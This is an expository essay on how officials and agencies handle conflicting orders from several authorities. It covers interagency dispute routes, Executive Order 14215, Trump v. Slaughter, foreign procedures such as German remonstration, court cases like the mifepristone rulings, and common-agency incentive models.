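Jacob Gersen (2006) argues in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* that lawmakers may gain from giving two agencies the same task, because competition gives each a reason to work harder and share what it knows. The drawbacks are duplicated work and, sometimes, contradictory instructions. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi (2012) doubt that merging the agencies is usually the remedy, because a merger is expensive and the two halves may go on disagreeing inside one department. Freeman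 and Rossi would rather have agencies consult each other, sign agreements and write rules jointly.

In August 2005, Virginia's environmental department, which applies federal air-quality standards in the state, told the power company Mirant that its coal plant in Alexandria could push local pollution over those standards and that it had to act at once. Mirant shut the plant down. But central Washington depended on the plant for reliable electricity, and in December the federal Energy Secretary used an emergency power to order Mirant to run it when the supply was at risk. Mirant obeyed, and Virginia later fined it for exceeding an air-quality limit while the order was in force. Congress resolved this conflict for later cases in 2015, when it changed the law so that a company doesn't violate environmental rules by complying with such an emergency order.

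### The American routes

Two federal agencies that disagree have five main ways to settle the matter.

| Route | Who may start it | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Either agency | The two agencies | Mostly in practice; courts seldom enforce it |
| White House review of a draft regulation | The agency that wrote the draft, which must submit it if it is significant | The budget office, and the President if that fails | Within the executive branch, as far as statutes allow |
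| Referral to the Attorney General | Either agency | The Attorney General | Within the executive branch |
| Opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel | The White House counsel, an agency or another part of the Justice Department | The Office, on the Attorney General's behalf | Within the executive branch |
| Lawsuit | An agency with its own power to go to court | A judge | Yes, on both agencies |

The Corps and the EPA used two of these routes in their dispute over who had the final say on which waters the 1972 act covered. In September 1979 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti advised the Army that the EPA did. Ten years later the two agencies signed an agreement under which the Corps would make most of these decisions in practice and the EPA would take over special cases. Civiletti had settled the legal question, but someone still had to inspect the sites, and the Corps was already handling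 the permits.

These agreements are the most common tool Freeman and Rossi describe. They are quick, and the people who sign them know the work. But a new agency head can usually drop an agreement that a predecessor signed.

White House review applies only to regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the budget office, sends drafts of significant regulations to other agencies for comment and tries to reconcile their objections. Under Bill Clinton's 1993 executive order, a dispute the office can't resolve goes to the President. Only the budget director, the head of the agency issuing the regulation, or the head of another agency with a significant interest may refer it. Neither an inspector with contradictory instructions about a factory nor the factory's owner can use this process.

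The main text on legal disputes is Jimmy Carter's order of July 1979, which appears on the Office of the Federal Register's page *Executive Order 12146*. It encourages agencies to submit any legal dispute they can't resolve to the Attorney General, including a dispute about which of them has jurisdiction over a programme. If the President can dismiss both agency heads without giving a reason, they must submit the dispute before either agency goes to court, unless a statute assigns it to somebody else.

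The Attorney General normally leaves disputes between agencies to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small group of lawyers inside the Justice Department. According to the department's page *Office of Legal Counsel*, requests for the office's opinions typically concern complex and important questions, or questions on which two or more agencies disagree. The Judiciary Act of 1789 already required the Attorney General to advise the President and the heads of departments on questions of law, according to another Justice Department account.

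No general statute makes these opinions binding on other agencies. Agencies follow them by long custom, and an official who relied on one has a good defence if somebody later accuses her of breaking the law. The custom used to be weaker for independent agencies, whose heads the President could dismiss only for misconduct or similar causes. In a 2010 memorandum David Barron, then OLC's acting head, wrote that the office would give such an agency a written opinion only if the agency first agreed in writing to follow it. An independent agency could therefore avoid an unwanted ruling by not requesting an opinion.

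Lawsuits between agencies are rare because the Justice Department represents most of them in court and would have to argue both sides. In one exception, the EPA ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, to reduce pollution from its coal plants. The Authority can conduct its own litigation, and in 2002 a federal appeals court let it contest the order even though both parties belonged to the executive branch. A year later the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the Authority had broken the law. It held that the EPA's order had no binding force until the agency proved the violations in court.

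### A single reading of the law for the whole executive branch

On 18 February 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which replaced custom with a binding rule. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) justifies the order on the grounds that the Constitution vests all executive power in the President, so he supervises every official who exercises any of it. The order also extends White House review of regulations to independent agencies, but exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

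Section 7 of *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025) makes the opinions of the President and the Attorney General on questions of law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". It also forbids employees to advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States in regulations, guidance or litigation without permission from the President or written permission from the Attorney General. It does not prevent employees from arguing the point with their superiors before the government takes a position.

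The practical case for the rule is that when the Corps and the EPA read the same statute differently, a landowner can't rely on either of them, so somebody has to choose. The objection is that Congress sometimes gave two agencies a say because it wanted two opinions, and sometimes gave a decision to a commission to keep it away from the President.

The Democratic Party's national committees raised that objection over the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the campaign finance laws against both parties. When Congress created the commission after Watergate, it allowed no more than three of the six members to come from one party and required four votes for important decisions. The committees feared that their political opponent could now dictate what the campaign finance laws meant. Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed in *Democratic National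 Committee v. Trump* (2025) that a loss of the commission's independence would be an "immense threat to our democratic elections". But he dismissed the case because nobody had yet applied section 7 to the commission and the plaintiffs could show no injury.

The government's counsel conceded that section 7 operates only through a formal legal opinion that shows it is meant for the whole executive branch, so a private telephone call from the White House doesn't count. Counsel for the commission also conceded that its members would vote according to their own judgment even if they received such an opinion. Bloomberg Law reported that Ali told the committees the court's "doors are open" if circumstances change. The law firm Skadden's undated *Trump Administration Regulatory Litigation Tracker* lists no pending case against the order.

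Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) have had more visible effects than section 7 itself. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, and it had long held that it could not rule on whether a statute was constitutional. In September 2025, OLC's *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Authority to Adjudicate Constitutional Questions* concluded that the Board's judges must resolve constitutional arguments that the executive branch raises in such appeals. OLC addressed the opinion to the President's counsel, so someone other than the agency can request a ruling on the agency's powers.

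One of these appeals concerned Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two immigration judges whom the Justice Department dismissed in 2025, citing only the President's constitutional powers. An administrative judge reversed the dismissals because the department had not followed the procedure in the civil service statute, and declined to consider the constitutional argument. According to FEDmanager's *MSPB Upholds "At-Will Article II Removals" Despite Conflict with CSRA*, the department replied that it wasn't asking the Merit Systems Protection Board to strike the statute down, only to find that the statute could not constitutionally protect these two people in their particular jobs. The Board's two members ruled for the department in March 2026, in *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026). They departed from decades of precedent, according to Government Executive's *MSPB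 relinquishes jurisdiction over some federal worker appeals* (2026). The *Corrected Opening Brief* (2026) in the appeal that followed argues that Congress may regulate the removal of lower-ranking officers and that the Board got the law wrong.

The Board might have reached this result without OLC's opinion, since the department's narrower argument let it avoid its old rule. The arrangement is still hard to defend, because the Justice Department was the employer in the dispute and one of its own offices had already advised that the judges hearing such disputes must consider the employer's argument. An *Amicus Brief* (2026) filed in the Supreme Court, which is mainly about whistleblowers, objects that OLC was instructing the Board's members how to rule "on pain of removal". That overstates the opinion, which required the members to decide the question but not to rule a particular way, although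 the threat of removal was real.

OLC can also tell officials that they need not follow a statute. According to Executive Functions, it concluded on 1 April 2026 that the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which requires the preservation of White House records, is unconstitutional and that the President "need not further comply with its dictates". Historians and transparency groups sued. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act likely constitutional and ordered most of the White House staff to comply with it, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). For the staff it covers, the judge's order prevails over OLC's opinion, and even Executive Order 14215 has to be carried out "consistent with applicable law". When OLC considers a statute void, other executive branch officials have no such court order to rely on until somebody sues.

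### Trump v. Slaughter

An arbiter who can dismiss the losing side can usually expect it to comply. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

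On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit was unconstitutional, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, that officials who help him use it must answer to him, and that they answer to him only if he can remove them. He found the same view in the debates of the First Congress in 1789. He considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, judge violations in its own hearings and sue companies to be executive.

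Roberts also denied that independent agencies had ever been free of politics. He argued that they merely depended more on Congress, and he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor, to support this. But Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution doesn't specifically address removal and that its drafters didn't debate it. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. On the same day, the Court upheld the job protection of the Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, relying on a distinct historical tradition dating to the early national banks. This exception is the least convincing part of the two rulings, because the Reserve also supervises and regulates private banks, which looks executive under the test Roberts applied to the FTC.

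In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that members of dozens of similar commissions now serve at the President's pleasure. The Court left open how its ruling applies to specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly address lower-ranking officers, the category on which the fired immigration judges' case depends.

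The ruling extends the reach of the 1979 order without changing its text. Carter required only agencies whose heads the President could dismiss at will to refer their legal disputes to the Attorney General. The FTC now joins that group, so it would have to take a legal dispute with, say, the Department of Commerce to the Attorney General before suing.

Congress gave a commission's decisions to its commissioners, and *Slaughter* did not decide that the President may cast their votes. A commissioner who disagrees with an opinion from the Attorney General can still vote against it, but she can lose her job for doing so. The promise that counsel for the Federal Election Commission made in Ali's courtroom is therefore less reliable than it was in 2025, assuming that the decision covers that commission too. Congress can still make a commission harder for the President to direct. The Research Service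 suggests requiring more than a simple majority for action, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. But a president could dismiss the members who refuse, and the commission might then be unable to act.

### A tribunal in France and a duty to negotiate in South Africa

France has a related problem in its courts. The ordinary courts, under the *Cour de cassation*, and the administrative courts, under the *Conseil d'État*, are separate systems, and neither is superior to the other. When they disagree about which should hear a case, the *Tribunal des conflits* decides, and both must accept its decision. Its judges come in equal numbers from the two highest courts. The justice minister used to preside and could break a tie, until a 2015 law ended that role.

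The prefect, who represents the central government in each region or department, can start the process if he thinks an ordinary court is hearing a case that belongs to the administrative courts. The case then stops until the Tribunal rules. The Tribunal also helps people whose cases both court systems have refused to hear.

The Tribunal gained a further power because of a passenger named Rosay, who was hurt when a private car collided with an army vehicle. The ordinary courts blamed the army driver and the administrative courts blamed the private driver, so Rosay could not collect damages from either. In 1932 parliament allowed the Tribunal to decide the substance of such cases itself, and it decided Rosay's case the following year.

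The Tribunal settles disputes between courts, so it would not have decided whether the Corps or the EPA had authority over a swamp. An American agency might still envy its composition, because neither court system can outvote the other, whereas the Attorney General runs a department that can itself be a party to disputes.

South Africa's 1996 constitution requires all organs of state to avoid legal proceedings against one another. Those in an intergovernmental dispute must make every reasonable effort to settle it through the procedures provided for the purpose, and must exhaust all other remedies before going to court. A judge who isn't satisfied that they have done this can send the dispute back to them. A 2005 act sets out a procedure for disputes between different governments, such as a province and a municipality. One side formally declares a dispute, the parties meet, and a facilitator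 helps them negotiate.

In 2001 the National Gambling Board asked the Constitutional Court to stop the province of KwaZulu-Natal from setting up its own system for monitoring gambling machines. The Court refused to hear the case because the two sides had not made a proper attempt to settle it themselves, as their duty required.

South Africa's duty to negotiate before suing is cheaper for governments than a lawsuit, and it reveals misunderstandings that lawyers' letters might make harder to resolve. It also favours whichever side benefits from delay. A province already running its own system, for example, loses little by negotiating for another year. The duty binds only the governments, so an official with conflicting instructions from them still has no rule about which to follow while they talk.

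## What should an official do until the conflict is settled?

An arbiter can take years to settle a conflict between orders, while the official who received them often has only days to act. A few institutions have written rules for the interval, which set out whom the official must tell, whether she must act before she gets an answer, and who is responsible if the act later proves unlawful. The rules mostly leave open which order is right.

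### Show the first order, then obey the second

The American navy's procedure is Article 1024 of the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990), an edition that the Marine Corps still publishes. It applies when an officer receives an order that cancels, suspends or changes one from another superior. The chapter on command, the U.S. Navy's *Precedence, Authority and Command*, has her take three steps:

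1. She shows the original order to the superior who gave the later one, unless she has instructions not to, and sets out the facts in writing.
2. If that superior still insists, she obeys the later order.
3. She reports the circumstances to the superior who gave the original order.

Enlisted sailors do the same but need not put anything in writing. If the superior who insists overrides someone who commands both him and the officer, he must immediately report this to that person and show that the public interest required it.

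The first step probably ends many conflicts, because the second superior may not have known about the earlier order. If he insists anyway, his order prevails for the moment, even over instructions from the Secretary of the Navy. This apparent exception to rank keeps the ship operating until the reports arrive. The superior whose order was overridden can then reverse the second order.

A report is little use, however, once the officer has done something irreversible. The first superior may also repeat the original order, which then becomes the latest one, and the officer has to switch orders and report again. In a navy, someone who commands both superiors can stop this, but a court and a minister have no common commander.

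### Object twice, then obey without liability

German civil servants use a procedure called remonstration when they doubt that an order is lawful. The German parliament's research service, in the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Informations- und Fragerecht eines Abgeordneten bezüglich Remonstrationen von Beamten* (2021), describes it as both a right and a duty. The justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, publishes the governing text, section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act. It starts from the principle that officials are fully and personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and then provides a way out:

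1. The official must raise her doubts with her direct superior without delay.
2. If he upholds the order and she still has doubts, she must take them to the next superior up.
3. If that superior confirms the order, she must carry it out, and she is no longer responsible for its lawfulness. She can demand the confirmation in writing.

The official cannot rely on the confirmation if the act would violate human dignity, or if it is a crime or a regulatory offence and she can recognise it as one. If an emergency leaves no time to reach the higher superior, the direct superior can demand immediate action. The official then has the same protection, with the same exceptions, and can ask for written confirmation afterwards. A parallel provision covers state and local officials, and the Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt reproduces it for the schools it runs.

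A soldier in Germany's military counter-intelligence service relied too much on this procedure. He had registered for the armed forces' messaging app with his pseudonymous work address, and in December 2020 the service forbade this on security grounds. He answered that he could not comply, because he sat on two staff councils and wanted to use every permitted channel. The service repeated the ban five days later. He kept the account until August 2022, and the service declared him a security risk.

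The Federal Administrative Court upheld that finding in BVerwG's *Feststellung eines Sicherheitsrisikos* (2025). The judges doubted that his email counted as remonstration, since he had mostly expressed dissatisfaction and had given no legal argument that anyone could check. He had also not gone to the next superior. Above all, he never claimed that deleting his account would be unlawful. He thought only that the ban was unlawful, because the service had not properly consulted the staff council. The judges added that public administration could not function if officials could hold up any act they thought unlawful, even when the illegality was not obvious, because so many legal questions are unsettled.

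Remonstration therefore protects the official but does not delay the order. Captain Little needed that protection. It is also fairer than leaving the risk with the subordinate, since the superior can change the order and usually has better legal advice. But both confirmations come from the same side of the dispute. If a court has ordered an agency to hand over a file and the minister has forbidden it, two confirmations from the ministry do not cancel the court's order.

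### Give the disputed thing to a court

Someone holding money that two people claim risks having to pay both. American law lets the holder avoid this through interpleader, a lawsuit that makes the claimants argue against each other. OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 22* reproduces the general rule, which covers anyone facing "double or multiple liability", including a holder who denies owing either claimant anything. A separate federal statute, in GovInfo's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, applies to property or debts worth at least $500 if the claimants are citizens of different states. The holder deposits the money or property with the court or gives a bond. Under a companion provision in PolicyRisk's *Process and Procedure*, the court can then stop the claimants from suing elsewhere. The court decides between the claimants and releases the holder.

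The Bank of England used the English version of this procedure for Venezuela's gold. Nicolás Maduro and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó each claimed to be president of Venezuela, and each had appointed a board to run its central bank. In May 2020 Maduro's board told the Bank of England to sell some of the gold, and Guaidó's board told it not to hand over the money. When Maduro's board sued, the Bank asked the judges to decide whose instructions to follow, as the High Court's *Deutsche Bank AG London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela* (2022) recounts. The judgment in vLex's *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v The "Guaidó Board"* values the gold at about $1.95 billion. Deutsche Bank, which owed the central bank about $120 million from a separate deal, paid that sum to court-appointed receivers.

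The High Court ruled for Guaidó's board in July 2020, but the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. Euronews (2021) reported that in December 2021 the Supreme Court found the Court of Appeal's approach "misplaced" because the British government had recognised Guaidó. The case went back to the High Court, which ruled against Maduro's board again in July 2022, according to JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold* (2022).

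For more than two years the Bank did not have to choose between the two boards, and the gold stayed intact. The delay hurt Venezuelans, because neither board could spend the money during the pandemic. The Bank's problem was also easier than most officials', because only one of the boards could lawfully speak for the central bank. It is harder for a judge to choose between two authorities when both are entitled to give orders.

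Interpleader has a further limit when the rivals are governments. After Howard Hughes died in 1976, California and Texas tax officials each claimed that he had been domiciled in their state and that his estate owed them inheritance tax. The estate's administrator tried to make them interplead, but in *Cory v. White* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many lawsuits in federal court, barred the suit. The Court let California sue Texas directly instead.

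Interpleader also requires something a court can hold, such as gold or money, so it doesn't work for an inspection or an arrest. An official can sometimes do something similar, for example by asking a judge to keep a disputed file under seal until the conflict is settled.

### Two orders about one drug

On Friday 7 April 2023, the FDA learned of two federal court rulings on mifepristone, a drug used in most American medication abortions, within about an hour of each other. In Texas, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk suspended the agency's 2000 approval of the drug at the request of doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion. In Washington State, Judge Thomas Rice barred the agency from reducing the drug's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia, which had sued to loosen the remaining restrictions on it.

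The maxims did not settle which order to follow. The judges had the same rank and had ruled on the same day. Rice's order covered fewer places, but that reflected who had sued before him and gave no reason to think that Kacsmaryk accepted an exception for those places.

Kacsmaryk had delayed the effect of his ruling for seven days so that the government could appeal, and government lawyers used the week well. They appealed the day he ruled. On Monday they told Rice about the ruling and asked what the FDA should do if it took effect. The White House rejected calls from some members of Congress to ignore Kacsmaryk.

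Rice replied on 13 April that the FDA had to follow his order whatever happened in Texas. By then the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, had restored the drug's 2000 approval but left later changes suspended, including the rules that let patients take the drug up to ten weeks into pregnancy and receive it by post. Rice's order protected those rules too, so a smaller conflict remained. Justice Alito paused the Texas ruling on 14 April, the day it was due to take effect. A week later the Supreme Court suspended the whole ruling during the appeal. In June 2024 the justices unanimously ended the doctors' challenge because the doctors had not shown that the FDA's decisions injured them.

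So the agency never had to disobey either judge. Its lawyers told one judge about the other's order, roughly as the Navy requires of an officer, and went to the next level up, roughly as Germany requires of an official. Neither step would have been enough without the seven days. The German Constitutional Court's three-month deadline had likewise given the Bundesbank time.

The FDA could perhaps have obeyed both judges by leaving the manufacturers alone. Kacsmaryk suspended the drug's approval but did not order the agency to take it off the shelves, and the agency often chooses not to act against unapproved products. But pharmacies and manufacturers would then have been handling a drug without a valid approval, protected only by the agency's promise not to enforce the law.

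Alito, who dissented from the order of 21 April, pointed out that the government had not appealed against Rice's ruling, but had then cited the confusion between the two rulings as a reason to suspend the Texas one. That criticism is fair whatever one thinks of the Texas decision. An official who prefers one of two orders can challenge only the other and still appear neutral. The best protection against this is for her to ask for both to be suspended, or at least to tell the higher court why she has challenged only one.

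### Alabama's probate judges

In January 2015 Callie Granade, a federal judge in Mobile, held that Alabama's ban on same-sex marriage violated the Constitution. She ordered the state's attorney general to stop enforcing it from 9 February. But her order did not name the elected probate judges who issued marriage licences in Alabama's 67 counties. On the evening of 8 February Roy Moore, the chief justice of the Alabama Supreme Court, forbade them to issue licences to same-sex couples.

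The next morning the probate judges in Birmingham and Montgomery issued marriage licences to all couples. Most of their colleagues turned same-sex couples away. Some, including Don Davis in Mobile, issued no licences at all. The governor said he would take no action against a probate judge for either choice, so each judge had to guess what a court might do later.

Several couples then brought Davis into the federal lawsuit. On 12 February Granade ordered him not to refuse them licences because of the ban. Her new order bound only Davis, but the other judges could now expect the same if somebody sued them, and within days most counties were issuing licences to same-sex couples.

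On 3 March the Alabama Supreme Court voted seven to one, with Moore not taking part, to order the probate judges to stop issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples. It reasoned that state courts may interpret the federal Constitution for themselves until the U.S. Supreme Court rules. Nearly all of the probate judges obeyed. About a week later the court explicitly extended its order to Davis.

An order from their own state's highest court now clearly bound the other probate judges, though they might find the federal court's opinion more persuasive. Only Davis was under direct orders from both courts, and he again stopped issuing licences to anyone.

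By closing the counter, the probate judge could claim to obey both orders. Granade had forbidden him to turn couples away because of the ban, and the Alabama court had forbidden him to give same-sex couples licences. Under state law, probate judges "may" issue licences, so he was not required to issue any. The claim was shaky, since he had closed the counter because of the dispute over the ban. A federal injunction also binds a state officer whatever his state's courts say, so issuing the licences was legally safer, and he risked contempt by refusing. The closure meant that every couple in the county had to marry somewhere else.

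Davis also tried a provisional decision. The original plaintiff, Cari Searcy, had sued because she wanted to adopt her wife's son. Davis granted a temporary adoption and said he would not make it final until the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled on same-sex marriage. This kept the family together legally for the time being but left them less secure than other families, and Searcy sued him again.

In May Granade extended her injunction to all the probate judges but suspended it until the U.S. Supreme Court ruled. On 26 June the Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a right to marry in every state. Moore told the probate judges in January 2016 that the Alabama court's order still bound them, and a state disciplinary court suspended him for the rest of his term. A few probate judges issued no licences to anyone until 2019, when the state replaced licences with a form that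 couples complete and the judge only records.

Davis and the FDA faced the same kind of conflict, but he had fewer ways to resolve it. In each dispute, only the U.S. Supreme Court had authority over both sides. It suspended Kacsmaryk's Texas ruling two weeks after he issued it, but in Davis's conflict it was already considering same-sex marriage in cases from other states and would not rule until June. Kacsmaryk delayed his own order, and Granade eventually delayed hers too. If she had done so in February, the counties would have followed the same law for four months, but that law would have been the same-sex marriage ban she had already found unconstitutional.

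### What private law adds

Trustees, solicitors and company directors are fiduciaries, people who must act loyally in someone else's interest, and they often owe that loyalty to several parties at once. In England the best-known statement of their duties is Lord Justice Millett's judgment in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), about a solicitor who acted for both the buyers of a house and their mortgage lender.

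Under Millett's rules, a fiduciary needs the informed consent of both clients before acting for two people whose interests may conflict. He must then serve each as faithfully as if he had no other client. If he cannot do his duty to one without failing the other, he may have to stop acting for at least one, and preferably both. He cannot excuse a breach by arguing that the duties were incompatible. In *Moody v Cox and Hatt* (1917), a solicitor sold trust property to his client and concealed valuations that suggested the price was too high. He argued that he owed secrecy to the trust, but the court let the client cancel the sale.

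This rule is strict, but a solicitor can avoid the conflict by declining the second client. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American definition of agency, which requires both the principal and the agent to agree to the relationship. Officials agree to take office, but the law determines which authorities may direct them and can add another at any time. It would be unfair to hold them liable to both sides for a conflict they could not have avoided.

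Disclosure still works well in public office because an official can nearly always tell each authority what the others have ordered, unless an order is secret.

Delay by consent is more difficult to justify. A minister may agree to wait for a judge's ruling, and a judge may extend a deadline, but neither can waive duties that a statute imposes for other people's benefit. Even if both Alabama courts had agreed that Davis should wait, the couples at his counter would not have consented to the delay.

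An official who resigns escapes the conflicting orders, but whoever takes over still faces them. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss the prosecutor only for extraordinary misconduct, so he refused and resigned. His deputy also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that same evening. Public anger at the resignations helped force Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, but few officials are prominent enough for their resignations to have that effect.

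Resigning may not immediately free an official from an order. In *Edwards v. United States* (1880), a Michigan township supervisor who faced an order to levy a tax to pay the township's debts replied that he had resigned. The Supreme Court held that under the common law his resignation did not take effect until someone with authority accepted it. Otherwise, local officials could have kept the creditors from being paid by resigning one after another.

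### Which option does least harm?

| What the official does | Can it be undone? | How long does it take? | Who bears most of the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the earlier order, obeys the later one and reports (Navy) | Only if the act itself can be reversed | Minutes to days | The superior who insists, and anyone the act harms |
| Objects to two superiors, then obeys (remonstration) | Only if the act itself can be reversed | Days, or no time in an emergency | The superiors and the state |
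| Gives the disputed asset to a court (interpleader) | Yes | Months or years | The claimant who needs the asset soonest |
| Asks courts to suspend or clarify their orders (FDA) | Yes, if she asks before the orders take effect | Days to weeks | People who lose if the wrong order stays in force |
| Stops the service for everyone (Mobile) | Mostly, but not the lost time | As long as the dispute lasts | The public |
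| Resigns | Rarely | At once, if someone accepts it | The official, then her successor |

Asking for a suspension is usually the best choice when a court is involved and there is time, because it keeps the official within the law and puts the question to someone who can answer it. Within a single hierarchy, the naval and German procedures are better than waiting, since most disagreements between superiors are too small to justify stopping work. Interpleader is the safest option for the person who uses it, but few official duties fit it. Closing the counter puts the whole burden on people who have no part in the dispute, even though it looks impartial.

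The common advice to preserve the status quo, or to choose whichever act is easiest to reverse, is sound for money and documents. It was much less helpful in the mifepristone case, where patients could not recover a lost chance to end a pregnancy early and the doctors who sued regarded every abortion as an irreversible harm. Keeping the drug available was still the more defensible interim choice, because the approval had been in force for over twenty years and a week's delay added little to what the doctors had already tolerated. These reasons concern the length of the delay and people's reliance on the approval, so an official who calls such a choice merely "reversible" is hiding a judgment about whose losses count.

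The conflict is easier to handle in the case of the file, which a court has ordered by Friday and a minister wants withheld until Monday. The agency's head should tell the judge and the minister about each other's orders and ask the judge for three more days. If the judge refuses, she can offer to lodge the file under seal on Friday, so that the court has it but the other party does not. If the judge refuses that too, and no higher court steps in by the deadline, she should hand the file over, because the court's order binds her until a court lifts it, and the minister cannot release her from it. She should also send the minister a written account the same day, so that he can still ask the court to limit how the other party uses the file.

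## Are agencies with several principals harder to control?

An agency head who tells a judge and a minister about each other's orders is trying to satisfy both, but economists and political scientists usually assume that agencies have aims of their own and pursue them when nobody stops them. If so, several principals who don't cooperate may control an agency less well than a single one would. Theorists have found different reasons why this might happen, each calling for a different remedy. There is much less evidence than theory, and the best of it comes from one survey of American officials.

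### Why separate principals offer weak incentives

An agent with many masters may still have only one principal if those masters have to decide together. A company's shareholders may disagree about its aims, but Bernheim and Whinston point out that company procedures force them to decide collectively on the managers' pay. Public bodies often have no such procedure, and Bernheim and Whinston call the lack of coordination between American state and federal agencies "notorious". In their model of common agency, each principal therefore chooses its own rewards and penalties, and the agent responds to all of them together.

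Maier and Ottaviani (2008), in *Information Sharing in Common Agency*, give the example of British cancer research. The charity Cancer Research UK and the publicly funded Medical Research Council often pay for the same projects, and both benefit from a discovery no matter which one paid for it.

Suppose three sponsors fund a laboratory. They can't see how hard its director works, only a measure of results that depends partly on his effort and partly on luck. If they tie his pay to the results, he works harder, but he also loses money when he is unlucky. He dislikes risk, so they have to pay him extra to accept it.

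A single sponsor would work out the best incentive like this:

1. The director receives an amount *a* for each unit of measured results, and *a* is the strength of the incentive. Effort *e* costs him *ke*²/2, so each further unit is harder than the last. He works until the reward for one more unit, *a*, equals its cost, *ke*. His effort is therefore *a/k*.
2. Luck has variance *v* and the director has risk aversion *r*. He needs extra pay of *rva*²/2 to accept the risk.
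3. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the sponsor, it keeps *a/k* − *a*²/2*k* − *rva*²/2, which is the value of the effort minus what the effort and the risk cost the director.
4. That amount is largest when 1 − *a* = *rkva*, which gives *a* = 1/(1 + *rkv*).

Now suppose *n* sponsors act separately. Sponsor *i* receives a share *b<sub>i</sub>* of the benefit and offers an incentive *a<sub>i</sub>*, and the director responds to the total, *A*. Each sponsor takes the others' offers as given and strengthens its own until *b<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>i</sub>* = *rkvA*. The left side is what the sponsor gains from more effort after paying its own reward, and the right side is what it must pay the director for the added risk, which depends on the total incentive he already faces. The shares sum to 1, so adding the *n* equations gives 1 − *A* = *nrkvA*, or *A* = 1/(1 + *nrkv*).

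The risk term now appears *n* times because each sponsor bears the whole cost of the risk it adds but receives only part of the benefit. Together they behave like a single principal whose agent dislikes risk *n* times as much. Dixit's *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) had already extended this kind of model to more than two principals, with an agent who divides his effort among several tasks. This could help explain why public agencies so rarely pay for results.

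| Number of principals | Total incentive if *rkv* = 1 | Total incentive if *rkv* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

With three sponsors and *rkv* = 1, the director makes half the effort he would make for one. The total net benefit falls by only a quarter, because the costs of effort and risk fall too. The loss is much smaller when results are easy to measure. If *rkv* = 0.1, incentives under three sponsors have 0.77 of their ideal strength, compared with 0.91 under one.

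In this model, the sponsors' offers add up to the same total however they share the benefit, but the individual offers change. Three equal sponsors each offer 1/12. If one receives 80% of the benefit and the others 10% each, the large sponsor offers 0.55 and the small ones offer −0.15 each. The small sponsors would pay the director less when results are good and more when they are bad. In effect, they weaken the large sponsor's incentive by selling him insurance against it. A legislative committee may do something similar when it shelters an agency from a president's displeasure over a goal the committee doesn't much care about.

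The model assumes that the director must accept every sponsor's terms or leave. A real laboratory could refuse a sponsor, but a public agency must answer to legislatures and courts. An agency's principals seldom offer it money, though, and Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, replaces payment with the favours and public abuse that a congressional committee can use. Agency heads dislike embarrassment partly because it makes their own staff harder to manage.

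### What happens when principals know more

If there is no luck in the measure, *v* is zero and the formula gives full incentives for any number of principals. More generally, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman prove in *Common Agency and Coordination* that principals with complete information can act separately and still get an efficient action, provided that each one's offers truthfully reflect what the possible actions are worth to it. They apply this to interest groups that lobby a government over taxes. "Efficient" here refers only to those who take part in the bargain, so people without a lobby may still lose from it.

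Having several principals is a problem mainly when they can't see what the agent is doing. Maier and Ottaviani show that sharing what they know can make things worse for the principals. When two principals each reward a separate measure of the agent's performance, neither one's best incentive depends on what the other offers. If they share their measures so that both can reward both, each has a reason to offer less and let the other do more.

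They illustrate this with Adam and Eve bringing up their third son, Seth. Adam knows less than Eve about how hard Seth tries. If Adam also cares somewhat less about the result, the parents do better by keeping their information to themselves. If he cares much less, or cares more than Eve does, they do better by sharing it. The result holds for two principals who use simple linear rewards, so we can't infer much from it about a particular ministry. It still gives reason to doubt that publishing every performance figure always improves public services.

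### How much room disagreement leaves an agency

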